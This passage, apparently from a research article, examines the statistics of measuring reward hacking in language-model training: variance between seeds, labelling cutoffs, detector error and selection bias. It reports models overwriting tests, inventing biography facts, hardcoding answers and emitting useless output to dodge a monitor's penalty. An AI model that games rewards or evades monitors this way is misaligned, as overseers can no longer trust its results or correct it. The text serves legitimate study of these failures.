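Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems. Without any monitor, hacking emerged in all ten runs on the standard hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. This fits the weights calculated above, since easier problems produce more honest successes, which reduce the influence of each early hack.

To test whether the clean runs were merely slow to break out, the researchers extended the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, and almost nothing changed. If breakouts had continued at the same pace, each of the four clean runs would have had a 60% chance of breaking out in the second half, and the chance of all four staying clean would have been only about 3%. Some runs seem to settle early into solving problems without hacking and stay that way.

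Even so, the difference between six breakouts in ten runs and ten in ten has a p-value of 0.09 on Fisher's test. The evidence that easier problems reduce hacking is stronger than this test alone would indicate, because runs with monitors showed the same pattern. Hacking also started 70 steps later on average on the easy problems (p < 0.001), a difference that a count of breakouts doesn't capture.

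Another experiment tested whether a probe trained on a few runs would work the same way on others. The researchers trained the probe on the outputs of three unmonitored runs, then used it to penalize hacking in ten new runs, three with the same seeds and seven with different ones. The penalty suppressed hacking in both groups. They also measured drift, the change in the probe's score when it is computed from the trained model's internal activity instead of the original model's. Drift was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.01) on the three familiar seeds and −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27) on the seven new ones.

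All ten runs used the same flaw and the same kind of problems, and the seed mainly changed the order of the data. A researcher who had tried the probe only on the original three seeds would have concluded that training against it left the model's representations intact. Seeds used to develop a method are therefore poor evidence of how it behaves on new seeds, even when the exploit stays the same.

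### When identical runs agree

Runs should vary less when the model has little to discover, and Wong and colleagues' biography environment fits this. The reward there gives detail double weight, and inventing facts takes no special insight. Across ten unmonitored runs, the average detail score was 0.96 out of 1 with a standard error of 0.01, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.03.

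A simple formula covers both situations. If a run breaks out with probability q and then hacks at rate H, while other runs do not hack at all, the standard deviation between runs is

H × √(q(1 − q)).

Variation between identical runs is zero when hacking breaks out in all of them or none of them, and largest when it breaks out in half. Unmonitored baselines will therefore look stable, since hacking nearly always breaks out in them on hard problems, while a method that works only some of the time will look erratic. Researchers who estimate the noise from repeated baseline runs and apply it to the method will underestimate the method's uncertainty, possibly by a lot.

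Runs can also diverge after they have all learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues taught their models about the three hacks through synthetic documents, then trained each model twice with reinforcement learning. Both runs of Olmo-7B learned to hack, but one then scored 65% and the other 39% on Frame Colleague, which tests for misalignment rather than hacking.

The gap is probably too large to come from sampling the models' answers. If each score came from 100 answers, which would explain the whole-number percentages, a difference of 26 points would be almost four standard errors. Part of the gap may come from the choice of checkpoint, since the researchers hand-picked a saved version of each model from just after its hacking peaked. The first run was not worse on every test, since it scored 4% on a test of whether models disrupt monitoring, while the second run scored 10%.

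In this experiment, identical runs were more consistent in whether they learned to hack at all. Both runs of each Olmo model learned to hack, and neither run of any GPT-OSS model did. Two matching runs are weak evidence of reliability, though, because a method with a 50% chance of producing hacking in each run would give a matching pair half the time.

### Why ordinary test scores can mislead about noise

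Mathematics and coding scores can vary little between training runs that differ only in their seed, so researchers used to measuring these abilities may expect two or three runs to be enough. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs with different seeds averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six mathematics benchmarks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found standard deviations between seeds of at most about half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. Such scores add up many small improvements on different problems, so no single discovery determines the total.

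*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 5 to 12 points across three GRPO runs, depending on the test. The hacking results vary even more, and their average may not be close to the result of any single run.

Some papers also use "seed" for the random choices made while testing a model that has already been trained. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, without retraining any of them, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The noise was worst on small tests, such as one with 30 problems. This noise cannot explain the breakouts in *Steering RL Training*, where each run produced 1,130 test answers. If those answers were independent, sampling would add at most about 1.5 points of standard error.

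### What a few runs can establish

Suppose a method produces a hacking rate of 0% in half of its runs and 60% in the other half. Its true average is 30%, and the standard deviation between runs is also 30 points. The mean of three runs has a standard deviation of 30/√3, or about 17 points. That mean can only be 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%, so it can never equal the true average.

Two identical methods of this kind, with three runs each, will differ by at least 20 points 69% of the time and by at least 40 points 22% of the time. Researchers who keep the method that looks better will therefore often be choosing based on chance differences between runs.

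Adding exploits does not reduce the 17-point standard error from variation between runs, because a breakout can raise hacking across the whole suite at once. With five exploits and a standard deviation of 30 points between them, the total standard error is about 22 points.

A result of no breakouts looks more reassuring than it is. If the true chance of a breakout is q, then n independent runs all stay clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

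q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After three clean runs, the upper limit on a method's failure rate is 63%, because a method that fails that often still has a 1-in-20 chance of producing three clean runs. Five clean runs lower the limit to 45% and ten lower it to 26%, so a method with ten clean runs could still fail in about a quarter of its training runs.

Comparing two methods with three runs each also cannot reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 on Fisher's test, whatever the pattern of breakouts. The most extreme result is that all three runs of one method break out and none of the other's do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs break out, and two of them put all three in the same method, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Four runs per method could reach the threshold, but only if all four runs of one method broke out and none of the other's did.

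A t-test on the hacking rates themselves can give a much smaller p-value, for example when comparing rates of 50%, 55% and 60% with three zeros. That p-value can be misleading, because the test assumes that rates follow a bell curve and estimates their spread from only three runs per group. When runs cluster at two extremes, three runs can fall in the same cluster by chance, which makes the estimated spread far too small.

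A well-measured baseline helps more. If all ten unmonitored runs break out, as they did on Wong and colleagues' hard problems, and none of three runs with a new method do, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.003. That is good evidence that the method has an effect in that environment, but the true breakout rate with the method could still be as high as 63%.

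## What yes-or-no measures of hacking leave out

Researchers who count breakouts classify each training run as either hacked or clean. They make a similar yes-or-no judgment when they label a single rollout as a hack, and sometimes when they label a whole environment as hacked. Each label discards information, and a small suite provides little information to begin with.

### Labeling a rollout

A model's measured hacking rate can change several-fold depending on what counts as a hack. On some programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved small inputs by brute force and printed a fixed answer for all larger ones, because that answer was usually right. Gabor and colleagues classed such shortcuts as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. Their judge, GPT-5, marked 4.5% of Claude's runs as hacking. Including the shortcuts raises the rate to 25.3%.

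When hacking is a matter of degree, researchers need a cutoff to label it yes or no. In the biography environment, Wong and colleagues scored detail by the number of checkable claims, up to 15, and correctness by the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. They counted a biography as a hack if its detail score was above 0.70 and its correctness score was below 0.20. A biography with 15 claims is therefore a hack if two are correct, but not if three are. A single checking error could change the label, and the model that checked the claims agreed with human reviewers 88.5% of the time.

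The average scores contain information that the labels leave out:

| Biography models | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Trained with the flaw, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Trained with the flaw, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Trained with the flaw, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The improved probe lowered the hacking rate by 9 points, but correctness stayed at 0.11. Detail fell, so some biographies probably dropped below the cutoff by making fewer claims rather than more accurate ones. The improved judge removed essentially all hacking by this definition, but the models trained with it still got a smaller share of claims right than models trained without the flaw.

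### Labeling an environment

Suppose a suite has five environments, and a researcher counts an environment as hacked if the model hacks in more than half of its rollouts. The suite's score is the share of environments hacked, so it can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If a new variant lowers hacking in one environment from 55% to 45%, the score falls by 20 points, but if it lowers hacking from 95% to 55%, the score does not change. The average hacking rate over the suite would fall by 2 points in the first case and 8 in the second.

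Chance can produce the same jumps. Suppose a model hacks in exactly half of its rollouts in all five environments, and the researcher samples 25 rollouts from each. Every verdict is then a coin flip. The standard error from this sampling is 4.5 points for the average hacking rate and 22.4 points for the yes-or-no score. Two equally bad variants would differ by at least 40 points on the yes-or-no score about a third of the time, but by at least 20 points on the average rate less than 1% of the time.

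Yes-or-no scoring works worst when the true hacking rates are near the cutoff. Chance then produces much larger score differences between variants, so researchers who keep the best-scoring variant choose partly on luck, although each verdict also reveals less about the suite than an exact rate would. When the true rates are far from the cutoff, the verdicts are stable, but moderate improvements don't change the score.

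A cutoff can also hide differences between methods that all pass it. Khalifa and colleagues found that all four interventions they tested brought hacking below 20%, but one kept it near zero throughout. That intervention removed hacks from the supervised training data before reinforcement learning began.

### Labeling a training run

The two studies of test overwriting used different rules for counting a run as hacked. In December 2025, the researchers compared penalties with screening by counting the runs in which hacking exceeded 20%. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues called a run hacked if hacking responses outnumbered correct ones during training, a rule the first study had also used for other counts. They also called a run hacked if its share of correct answers fell below about 6%, half the original model's share.

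The rules can disagree, as three invented runs show:

| Hacking responses | Correct responses | Rule: hacking above 20% | Rule: hacks outnumber correct answers, or correctness collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | Hacked | Clean |
| 15% | 10% | Clean | Hacked |
| 0% | 2% | Clean | Hacked |

Comparing hacks with correct answers also makes the rule more lenient on easier problems. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the standard problems and 49% of the easy ones, so hacks had to make up a much larger share of responses on the easy set for a run to count as hacking. This may explain a little of why fewer runs hacked on easy problems, but probably not much, because hacking tends to rise steeply past both levels once it takes off.

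The third invented run resembles real ones. Correctness collapsed in 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 training runs. In some of these, the model avoided the monitor's penalty by giving useless answers, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!" A rule based only on hacking would count such a run as a complete success. Calling it hacked is reasonable when the useless answers are a way around the monitor. But one collapse happened in a version of the environment without the flaw, probably because partly correct code was rewarded. Reporting collapsed runs separately would avoid mixing these failures with real hacks.

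Yes-or-no labels are easier to justify for runs than for environments, because runs often split into those that discover the exploit and those that don't. Suppose hacking breaks out in three of ten runs under one method, and those runs then hack 80% of the time. Under another method, it breaks out in eight of ten runs, which then hack 30% of the time. Both methods average a 24% hacking rate. The share of runs where hacking breaks out shows that the first method usually works but sometimes fails badly, and that the second seldom works.

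When the two groups of runs are far apart, the exact cutoff hardly matters. If every run ends with a hacking rate either below 1% or above 40%, any cutoff between those figures gives the same count. Researchers can check this by moving the cutoff. Runs in medical chat did not split this way. The model sometimes agreed with wrong diagnoses even before training, and hacking grew gradually, so Wong and colleagues reported the average hacking rate instead of the share of runs that hacked.

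### When a suite reads zero

Once a method scores 0%, the suite cannot measure any further improvement or rank that method against another that also scores 0%. Suppose one method has a true hacking rate of 1% and another has 0.1%. With 100 independent rollouts each, both will score 0% about a third of the time.

The upper limit calculated earlier for clean training runs, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also applies to n independent clean rollouts. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit on the hacking rate is about 3% after a hundred clean rollouts and about 0.3% after a thousand. The approximation is too crude for a handful of training runs. After three clean runs, it gives 100% instead of 63%.

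The rule assumes that rollouts are independent. A thousand clean rollouts spread over five exploits can rule out an average rate above 0.3% for that model on those exploits. But they may amount to only five observations about new exploits, in which case the model could still hack on up to 45% of similar exploits. The results cannot show how correlated the rollouts are, because the scores are all zero and estimating a correlation requires variation.

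Models that never hack on easy tasks may do so on harder ones. Each step in Thaman's benchmark has a standard version and a hard one, which may have two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, or more hidden checks. Both versions have the same exploits, but an honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls on the hard version and 12 on the standard one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks, where Thaman puts the upper limit on their hacking rate at 1.3%, close to 3/240. On the hard tasks, Sonnet 4.5 hacked 1.8% of the time and Opus 4.5 1.2%.

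Thaman notes that Sonnet's rise is not statistically significant on its own. If the hard tests also had 240 scored steps, 1.8% would be about four hacks, and the difference between four and none has a p-value of about 0.12. The evidence across models is much stronger because the rate rose for all 13 (p < 0.001). But all 13 attempted the same tasks, so this supports a claim about these tasks more than one about difficult tasks in general.

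After anti-hacking training, a 0% hacking rate on easy tasks may mean only that the model had little to gain from hacking. Researchers could test this with harder versions of the same tasks, without inventing new exploits, though this would not provide evidence about new kinds of flaw.

### How detector errors distort low rates

A detector that makes mistakes creates a floor of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for models that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and the same arithmetic applies to hacks:

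measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real hacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest rollouts it wrongly flags. Suppose these are 90% and 2%, and training lowers the true hacking rate from 4% to 1%, a 75% reduction. The measured rate falls from 5.5% to 2.9%, a reduction of only about 48%. Even a model that never hacked would still have a measured rate of about 2%.

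Researchers can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. But they have to estimate both rates from rollouts checked by hand. Under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, estimating the 2% false-positive rate from 50 honest rollouts would by itself give the corrected rate a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the true rate of 1%. With 1,000 honest rollouts, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

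Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and found three false alarms, so 6% of flags were wrong. That does not mean the detector flags 6% of honest runs. With an average flagged rate of 6.5%, the false alarms would make up only about 0.4% of all runs. Missed hacks could matter far more. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no hacks, but by the rule of three, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still be hacks. At that upper limit, the true hacking rate would be almost 12%.

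Sensitivity is especially hard to measure when hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues found that their GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest solutions and missed 16.7% of hacks. The miss rate comes from two misses among 12 hacks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48%.

Detectors that look only at results can miss many hacking attempts. When METR read all the runs in three task families, it found far more hacking than it had from high scores alone, because many of the attempts had failed. Gabor and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale. On three ordinary problems, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers to a few tests into its code, and at least two of those solutions still failed tests that the model could see.

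If a detector has the same error rates on two models, the measured difference between them is smaller than the true difference but has the same direction. If the error rates differ, the direction can also be wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined judges that graded multiple-choice answers and found that they could be much more reliable on one model's answers than on another's. Applying the same error correction to both models could then reverse the comparison, with a confidence interval that excluded the true direction.

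Anti-hacking training can create this mismatch. In the first three runs that Wong and colleagues trained against a Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training those runs fell by 30% to 34%. Suppose training leaves the true hacking rate at 4% but changes the hacks enough to lower a detector's sensitivity from 90% to 50%. With a 2% false-positive rate, the measured hacking rate falls from 5.5% to 3.9%. To avoid this error, researchers need to check the detector by hand on the outputs of each method they compare.

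### Measures that keep more information

Counting attempted hacks can reveal a problem before successful hacks become common. In one of the runs where hacking broke out despite perfectly accurate screening, Wong and colleagues found that most of the responses left in training still overwrote the tests, either in a failed attempt or alongside a correct solution.

Attempts are also harder to define than successful hacks. In one programming task, METR saw models write code to read answers, on the false assumption that they were available. It counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating. Researchers should therefore report attempts alongside successful hacks and define each separately.

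Onset, the step at which hacking takes off, can distinguish methods that have the same number of breakouts. If all ten runs of one method break out around step 90 and all ten runs of another around step 350, both methods have a breakout rate of 100%. A run that stays clean for all 400 steps has an onset of "more than 400," not 400. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who outlive a study, can handle such runs. A later onset is not evidence that a method prevents hacking, since runs that stayed clean might break out with more training.

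Graded rates are the easiest alternative to yes-or-no verdicts, because researchers usually have to calculate them before applying a cutoff. Readers can't recover the rates from the verdicts alone, but if researchers publish the hacking rate for every run in every environment, readers can average the rates, look for separate groups or try a different cutoff.

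## How picking the best variant lowers the reported hacking rate

The simplest way to reuse a held-out suite is to train several variants of a method, test each one once and report the variant with the lowest hacking rate. Even if nobody changes a prompt or a monitor in response to the scores, the reported rate will usually be too low, because picking the lowest score favors variants that got lucky on the test as well as variants that hack less.

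### What determines a variant's measured rate

Suppose a team tests T variants on k environments, each with its own exploit, and trains s runs of every variant. Each variant has a true hacking rate, its average over new exploits and fresh training runs. Its measured rate is

true rate + suite difficulty + fit + run luck + rollout noise.

Suite difficulty is how much these particular exploits raise every variant's hacking rate. Fit is the difference between one variant's hacking rate on these exploits and the rate predicted from its true rate and the suite's difficulty. For example, a monitor whose instructions mention test files will look good on a suite full of overwritable tests. Run luck comes mostly from whether hacking happens to emerge in the s runs, and rollout noise comes from the model's random sampling of answers.

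Suite difficulty cannot affect which variant wins. If the suite contains unusually tempting exploits that add 10 points to every variant's rate, the ranking stays the same. The reported level is 10 points too high, but selection did not cause that error, and subtracting the rate of an untreated baseline on the same suite removes it. The other three errors differ between variants, and their combined variance is

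σ² = a²/k + b²/s + rollout noise.

Here a is the standard deviation of a variant's fit across exploits, and b is the standard deviation between identical training runs. If each run has m rollouts per environment and rates are in percentage points, the rollout noise is at most 2,500/(k × s × m).

The value of a should be smaller than the total spread between exploits, because that spread also includes differences in difficulty. If hacking rates have a standard deviation of 30 points between exploits and a is 15, shared difficulty has a standard deviation of √(30² − 15²), or about 26 points.

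Estimating *a* requires at least two variants tested on the same two exploits, which few published experiments provide. Wong and colleagues tested an improved probe and an improved judge, which reduced hacking almost equally in medical chat but by amounts 77 points apart in biographies. If fits are independent, this corresponds to an *a* of about 38 points. This is a very rough estimate from four numbers, and a probe and a language-model judge are unusually different variants. Two penalty sizes with the same monitor should suit similar exploits, so *a* could be far lower for them. The example below uses 15 points.

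### How much better the winner looks

Suppose 20 variants all have a true hacking rate of 50%. The team has five environments, trains three runs per variant and samples 100 rollouts from each run in each environment, with a = 15 and b = 30. The variance is 15²/5 = 45 from fit, 30²/3 = 300 from run luck and at most 1.7 from rollouts. These add up to about 347, so σ is 18.6 points.

When variants are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of T measured rates falls below the true rate by an average of

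c(T) × σ,

where c(T) is the expected maximum of T random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 20 variants c is 1.87, and the average gap is 35 points. The team reports a hacking rate of about 15% for a variant that really hacks half the time. Each of the 20 measurements was unbiased before the team picked one.

| Variants tested | c(T) | Average gap with σ = 18.6 points |
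|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 11 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 16 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 22 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 29 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 35 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 47 points |

Most of the bias comes from the first few variants. Reporting the better of two identical variants makes the hacking rate look 11 points lower than it is, while going from 10 variants to 20 adds only 6 points to the bias. The bias is therefore a problem even for a team that tried only a few settings.

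Yes-or-no scoring can create a large gap even when run luck and fit play no part. Suppose a team tests 20 variants like the one in the earlier coin-flip example, using five environments and 25 rollouts in each. On average, the best of the 20 will score 11% of environments hacked, 39 points below each variant's expected score of 50%. If the team instead ranked the variants by their average hacking rate over the same rollouts, the winner would look only about 8 points better than it is.

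### What retraining the winner removes

The 35-point gap in the main example is selection bias, and most of it disappears if the team retrains the winning variant. When errors are normal, each source of error contributes to this bias in proportion to its share of the variance. Run luck makes up 300 of the 347 units of variance, so it accounts for about 30 of the 35 points. Fit makes up 45 units and accounts for 4.5 points, and rollout noise accounts for about 0.2.

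New training runs have new luck, which averages zero. But the suite still contains the same five exploits, and the winner still suits them slightly better than exploits in general. After retraining, its expected rate on the suite is therefore 45.5%, and only new exploits would reveal the true 50%. The 4.5 points that survive retraining are suite overfitting. In general,

suite overfitting = c(T) × (a²/k) / σ.

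The table shows this formula's results for the same 20 variants with different numbers of exploits and runs. The true rate is 50% in every row.

| Exploits | Runs per variant | Winner's reported rate | Winner retrained, same suite | Selection bias | Suite overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% | 45.5% | 35 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 28% | 43% | 22 points | 7 points |
| 5 | Unlimited | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
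| 50 | 3 | 17% | 49.5% | 33 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 32% | 49% | 18 points | 0.9 points |

Adding training runs shrinks the total gap but increases the lasting part, which comes from overfitting to the exploit suite. With three runs per variant, chance breakouts largely decide which variant wins, and the five exploits have little influence. With ten runs there is less of this noise, so a variant that happens to suit those exploits is more likely to win. With unlimited runs, equally good variants would differ only in how well they suit the five exploits, so the whole gap would be suite overfitting.

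This makes retraining a poor check on a small suite. A team with three runs per variant would see its reported hacking rate rise from 15% to about 45% and realize something was wrong. A team with a very large number of runs would get 37.5% both times and might conclude the result was reliable, even though it is 12.5 points too low.

More runs still help, because they bring the reported rate closer to the truth and, when some variants really are better, make the team more likely to pick one. But only more exploits reduce suite overfitting, which remains however many runs the team does. With ten runs per variant, going from five exploits to 50 reduces suite overfitting about eightfold, though the total gap falls only from 22 points to 18 because extra exploits don't reduce run luck.

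### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculations assume normal errors and a run effect that is the same in every environment. A short simulation can check the arithmetic. Each of 20 variants gets five random fits with a standard deviation of 15 points and three random run effects with a standard deviation of 30 points. A variant's measured rate is 50% plus the average of its fits, the average of its run effects and a little rollout noise. The simulation picks the variant with the lowest measured rate, draws new run effects for it while keeping its fits, and finally draws new fits as well. Over many repetitions, the chosen variant's rate averages about 15% when it is picked, 45.5% after the new run effects and 50% after the new fits.

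Hacking rates from real runs often cluster at two extremes instead of following a bell curve. Suppose each run ends at either 20% or 80% with equal probability, which keeps the average at 50% and b at 30 points. A variant then has a 1-in-8 chance that all three of its runs end at 20%, and the chance that this happens to at least one of 20 variants is 93%. The average gap is between 33 and 34 points, of which about 5 remain after retraining, so the normal approximation works well here.

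The approximation fails when true rates are close to zero. Suppose hacking emerges in one out of six runs and reaches 60% in those runs, so each variant's true average is 10%. About 58% of such variants will show no hacking in three runs, so the best of 20 will almost certainly have a measured rate near zero. That rate cannot be much more than 10 points below the true one, but it would leave out essentially all the hacking that remains.

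A breakout may also affect some exploits and not others. If run luck were completely independent between environments, its variance would be b²/(k × s) instead of b²/s. In the main example, the gap would fall from 35 points to 19, and suite overfitting would rise from 4.5 points to 8. Real suites probably fall between these two cases, because a general habit of tampering with tests would spread across many environments, but a trick that depends on one file would not.

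Variants also tend to share some of their error. Two penalty sizes trained with the same monitor and seeds may both start hacking under the same data order, and any error they share cancels when they are compared, just as suite difficulty does. If all 20 variants shared half of the error variance, the gap would be about 25 points. Picking the best of 20 small adjustments to one method therefore distorts the reported rate less than picking the best of 20 unrelated methods, but it still distorts it.

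Selection bias also shrinks when the variants truly differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated the bias for a choice among three options, in units of the estimation error's standard deviation. When the options are equally good, the winner looks 0.85 better than it is. When neighboring options are one standard deviation apart, the bias is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the bias is only 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. A mistake in the original simulation had put the 0.54 figure at 0.22, so the bias shrinks more slowly than first reported.

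In a small suite, the variants' hacking rates cannot differ enough to reduce the bias much. With five exploits and three runs per variant, one standard deviation is about 19 points. Three hacking rates cannot all be three standard deviations (56 points) apart, because they would have to span 112 points. They can be one standard deviation apart, but the bias would still be 10 points.

Picking the variant with the lowest measured rate usually finds a better one than picking at random. If the true rates of the 20 variants vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's measured rate in the main example's set-up would average about 11% and its true rate about 41%. The team's data would then appear to show a drop of about 39 points from the 50% average, when the true drop was about 9.

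### How large the effect is on published benchmarks

Researchers have measured this kind of bias on tests of other abilities, where higher scores are better and selection inflates them. In *SOTA or Luck*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) split the tasks in each of 14 language-model benchmarks into random halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, the average error in the top model's score was 2.38 points. Because only the tasks changed, this error is equivalent to suite overfitting.

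The researchers also estimated the bias on the full benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks. The two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had scores about 0.9 points too high. On the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the leaders' scores were 3.1 and 3.9 points too high. When the leading models are about equally good, this bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

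Applying the same rule from 50 tasks down to five would turn 3 or 4 points into 10 to 12. That is close to the 12.5 points calculated above for five exploits and unlimited runs, though it is a long extrapolation from very different tests. Xu and colleagues used each model's published answers, so their figures leave out variation from retraining.

Their results also fit Smith and Winkler's point about true differences. Two of the benchmarks test customer-service agents, one in retail and one in telecoms, each with 114 tasks and seven models. In retail, where five models were too close to separate, the leader's score was 2.2 points too high. In telecoms, where one model was clearly ahead with 98%, the estimated bias was 0.2 points. Part of that difference may be because scores near 100% have little room to vary.

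Picking the best version of a single system has a similar effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for good prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. They then scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate set of questions and took the highest score, as a researcher reporting the best prompt would. That score exceeded their reference score by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method.

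However, the reference weights every prompt on the shortlist nearly equally, so some of that excess is the best prompt's real advantage. The researchers also repeatedly split the questions at random, picked a prompt on one part, and scored it on the rest. The average scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the same-question winner's, and this gap is a better estimate of the bias from picking and scoring a prompt on the same questions. In their simulations, the bias grew with the number of candidates, as c(T) would predict.

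Zhang and colleagues also point out that a reported best score can be meant to measure either how well the chosen version performs or how well the whole procedure of searching and keeping the winner performs on average. In anti-hacking research, retraining the winner and testing it on new exploits measures how well that version performs. Measuring the procedure requires repeating the search, because a recipe such as "tune the penalty on this suite and keep the best" might choose a different penalty each time.

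The most direct demonstration comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the difference is well within chance. A company that submitted both copies and published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

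The study also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points above its true level. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain from picking the best one would have been real.

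### Choices that count as rechecks

The formula needs T, the number of variants the team compared, but a paper's method section rarely includes it. Every option the team compares using scores on the held-out suite counts toward T, even if nobody thinks of it as a separate variant. Besides the penalty size, the team might use those scores to choose the prompt wording, the judge's threshold for flagging a hack, the checkpoint to evaluate, and the environments to include in the average.

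Trying three penalty sizes, two prompts, two judge thresholds and three checkpoints gives 36 combinations. If their errors were independent, c would be 2.1, compared with 0.85 for the three penalty sizes alone, which may be all that a paper mentions. The real figure would be lower, because checkpoints from one run share most of their random error. Results at different judge thresholds share even more if the thresholds are only used to relabel the same rollouts at the end.

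A team rechecks the held-out suite when it uses held-out scores to choose what to report, for example by comparing three checkpoints on the suite and reporting the best. Picking a checkpoint by its training reward, or a penalty size by hacking on the training exploits, does not count as rechecking because neither choice uses held-out scores.

Dropping an environment is an especially effective way to lower the reported hacking rate because it changes the average directly. Suppose hacking rates in five environments have a standard deviation of 30 points. Removing the environment with the most hacking lowers the average by c(5) × 30/4, or about 9 points, even though the model is the same. A broken detector can be a good reason to remove an environment. But researchers are more likely to check for one where the hacking rate is surprisingly high, so a detector that misses hacks may stay in the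 suite.

Golechha and colleagues are unusually open about such choices. They disclosed that they hand-picked checkpoints from just after hacking peaked. They also reported that they tried describing the hacks to the model as full code, in detailed English and through subtle hints, and chose detailed English because it produced hacking most consistently. They tried several strengths of the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during training, and set it to zero for the later experiments.

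These rules suit the researchers' purpose, since they needed models that hack. Because they disclosed the rules, a reader can tell that the hacking rates at the chosen checkpoints are high by design. The checkpoint rule does not use the misalignment scores, so it should bias those less. It is less clear whether the same is true of the KL setting, since weaker penalties also seemed to produce somewhat more misalignment.

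In a study of anti-hacking training, the opposite checkpoint rule, reporting the checkpoint with the least hacking, could make a temporary failure of training look like a success. In some of the same researchers' long runs, a model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. A team following this rule might report a checkpoint from the collapse.

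Wong and colleagues tried three penalty weights, three ways of applying the monitor, three monitor sensitivities, three levels of problem difficulty and four judge models, though not in every combination. The first three choices alone allow 27 combinations, and picking the lowest rate among 27 equally good ones would give a c of about 2.0. The researchers reported the sweeps instead of picking the lowest rate, and used the general lessons they drew to improve their monitors for the medical and biography environments.

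They also set aside some data for making choices. In the biography environment, they used 160 prompts to train and calibrate monitors and to select models, then tested on 373 others. This prevents a monitor from scoring best just because it happens to suit the test prompts. But all the prompts share one flaw, so a monitor can still score best because it suits that flaw.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* notes that researchers can easily correct for reporting the best of many candidates if they know the full list and fixed it before seeing the held-out data. Readers of a typical paper do not have that list. With σ at 18.6 points, a reported 15% could be the best of three variants that each have a true rate of 31%, or the best of 20 that each have a true rate of 50%.

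## How feedback from a small suite shapes the next version of a method

Picking the best of several finished variants lowers the reported hacking rate only by chance, which limits how far it can fall. A researcher who designs each variant after seeing how the last one failed doesn't depend on chance, because the failures show what to change.

Suppose 100 exploits exist, all equally common, and a model hacks on each half the time. A researcher tests the model on five, reads the failures and adds five rules to the monitor, each naming one exploit. The rules work perfectly on those five exploits and have no effect on the other 95. If the five exploits are the whole suite, the measured hacking rate falls from 50% to 0%, while the true rate across all 100 falls only to 47.5%. If the suite also contains 45 exploits that have no rules, the measured rate falls to 45%, which is close to the true rate.

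The rules remove 2.5 points of real hacking, but reporting 0% as the method's hacking rate on unseen exploits would be a mistake. Retraining with new seeds would not reveal the error, because the rules would block the same five exploits again. Retraining removed most of the bias in the earlier example of 20 equally good variants, but here the whole 47.5-point gap is suite overfitting.

The example assumes that blocking one exploit never helps with another, which is too pessimistic for similar exploits. If the five rules also removed a fifth of the hacking on the other 95, the true average would fall to 38%. How much a rule helps with other exploits probably depends on how similar they are to the one it blocks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports how well a hack detector trained in one domain works in another, on a scale where 0.5 is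 guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when moved between flattery and padded answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two domains was cheating on code.

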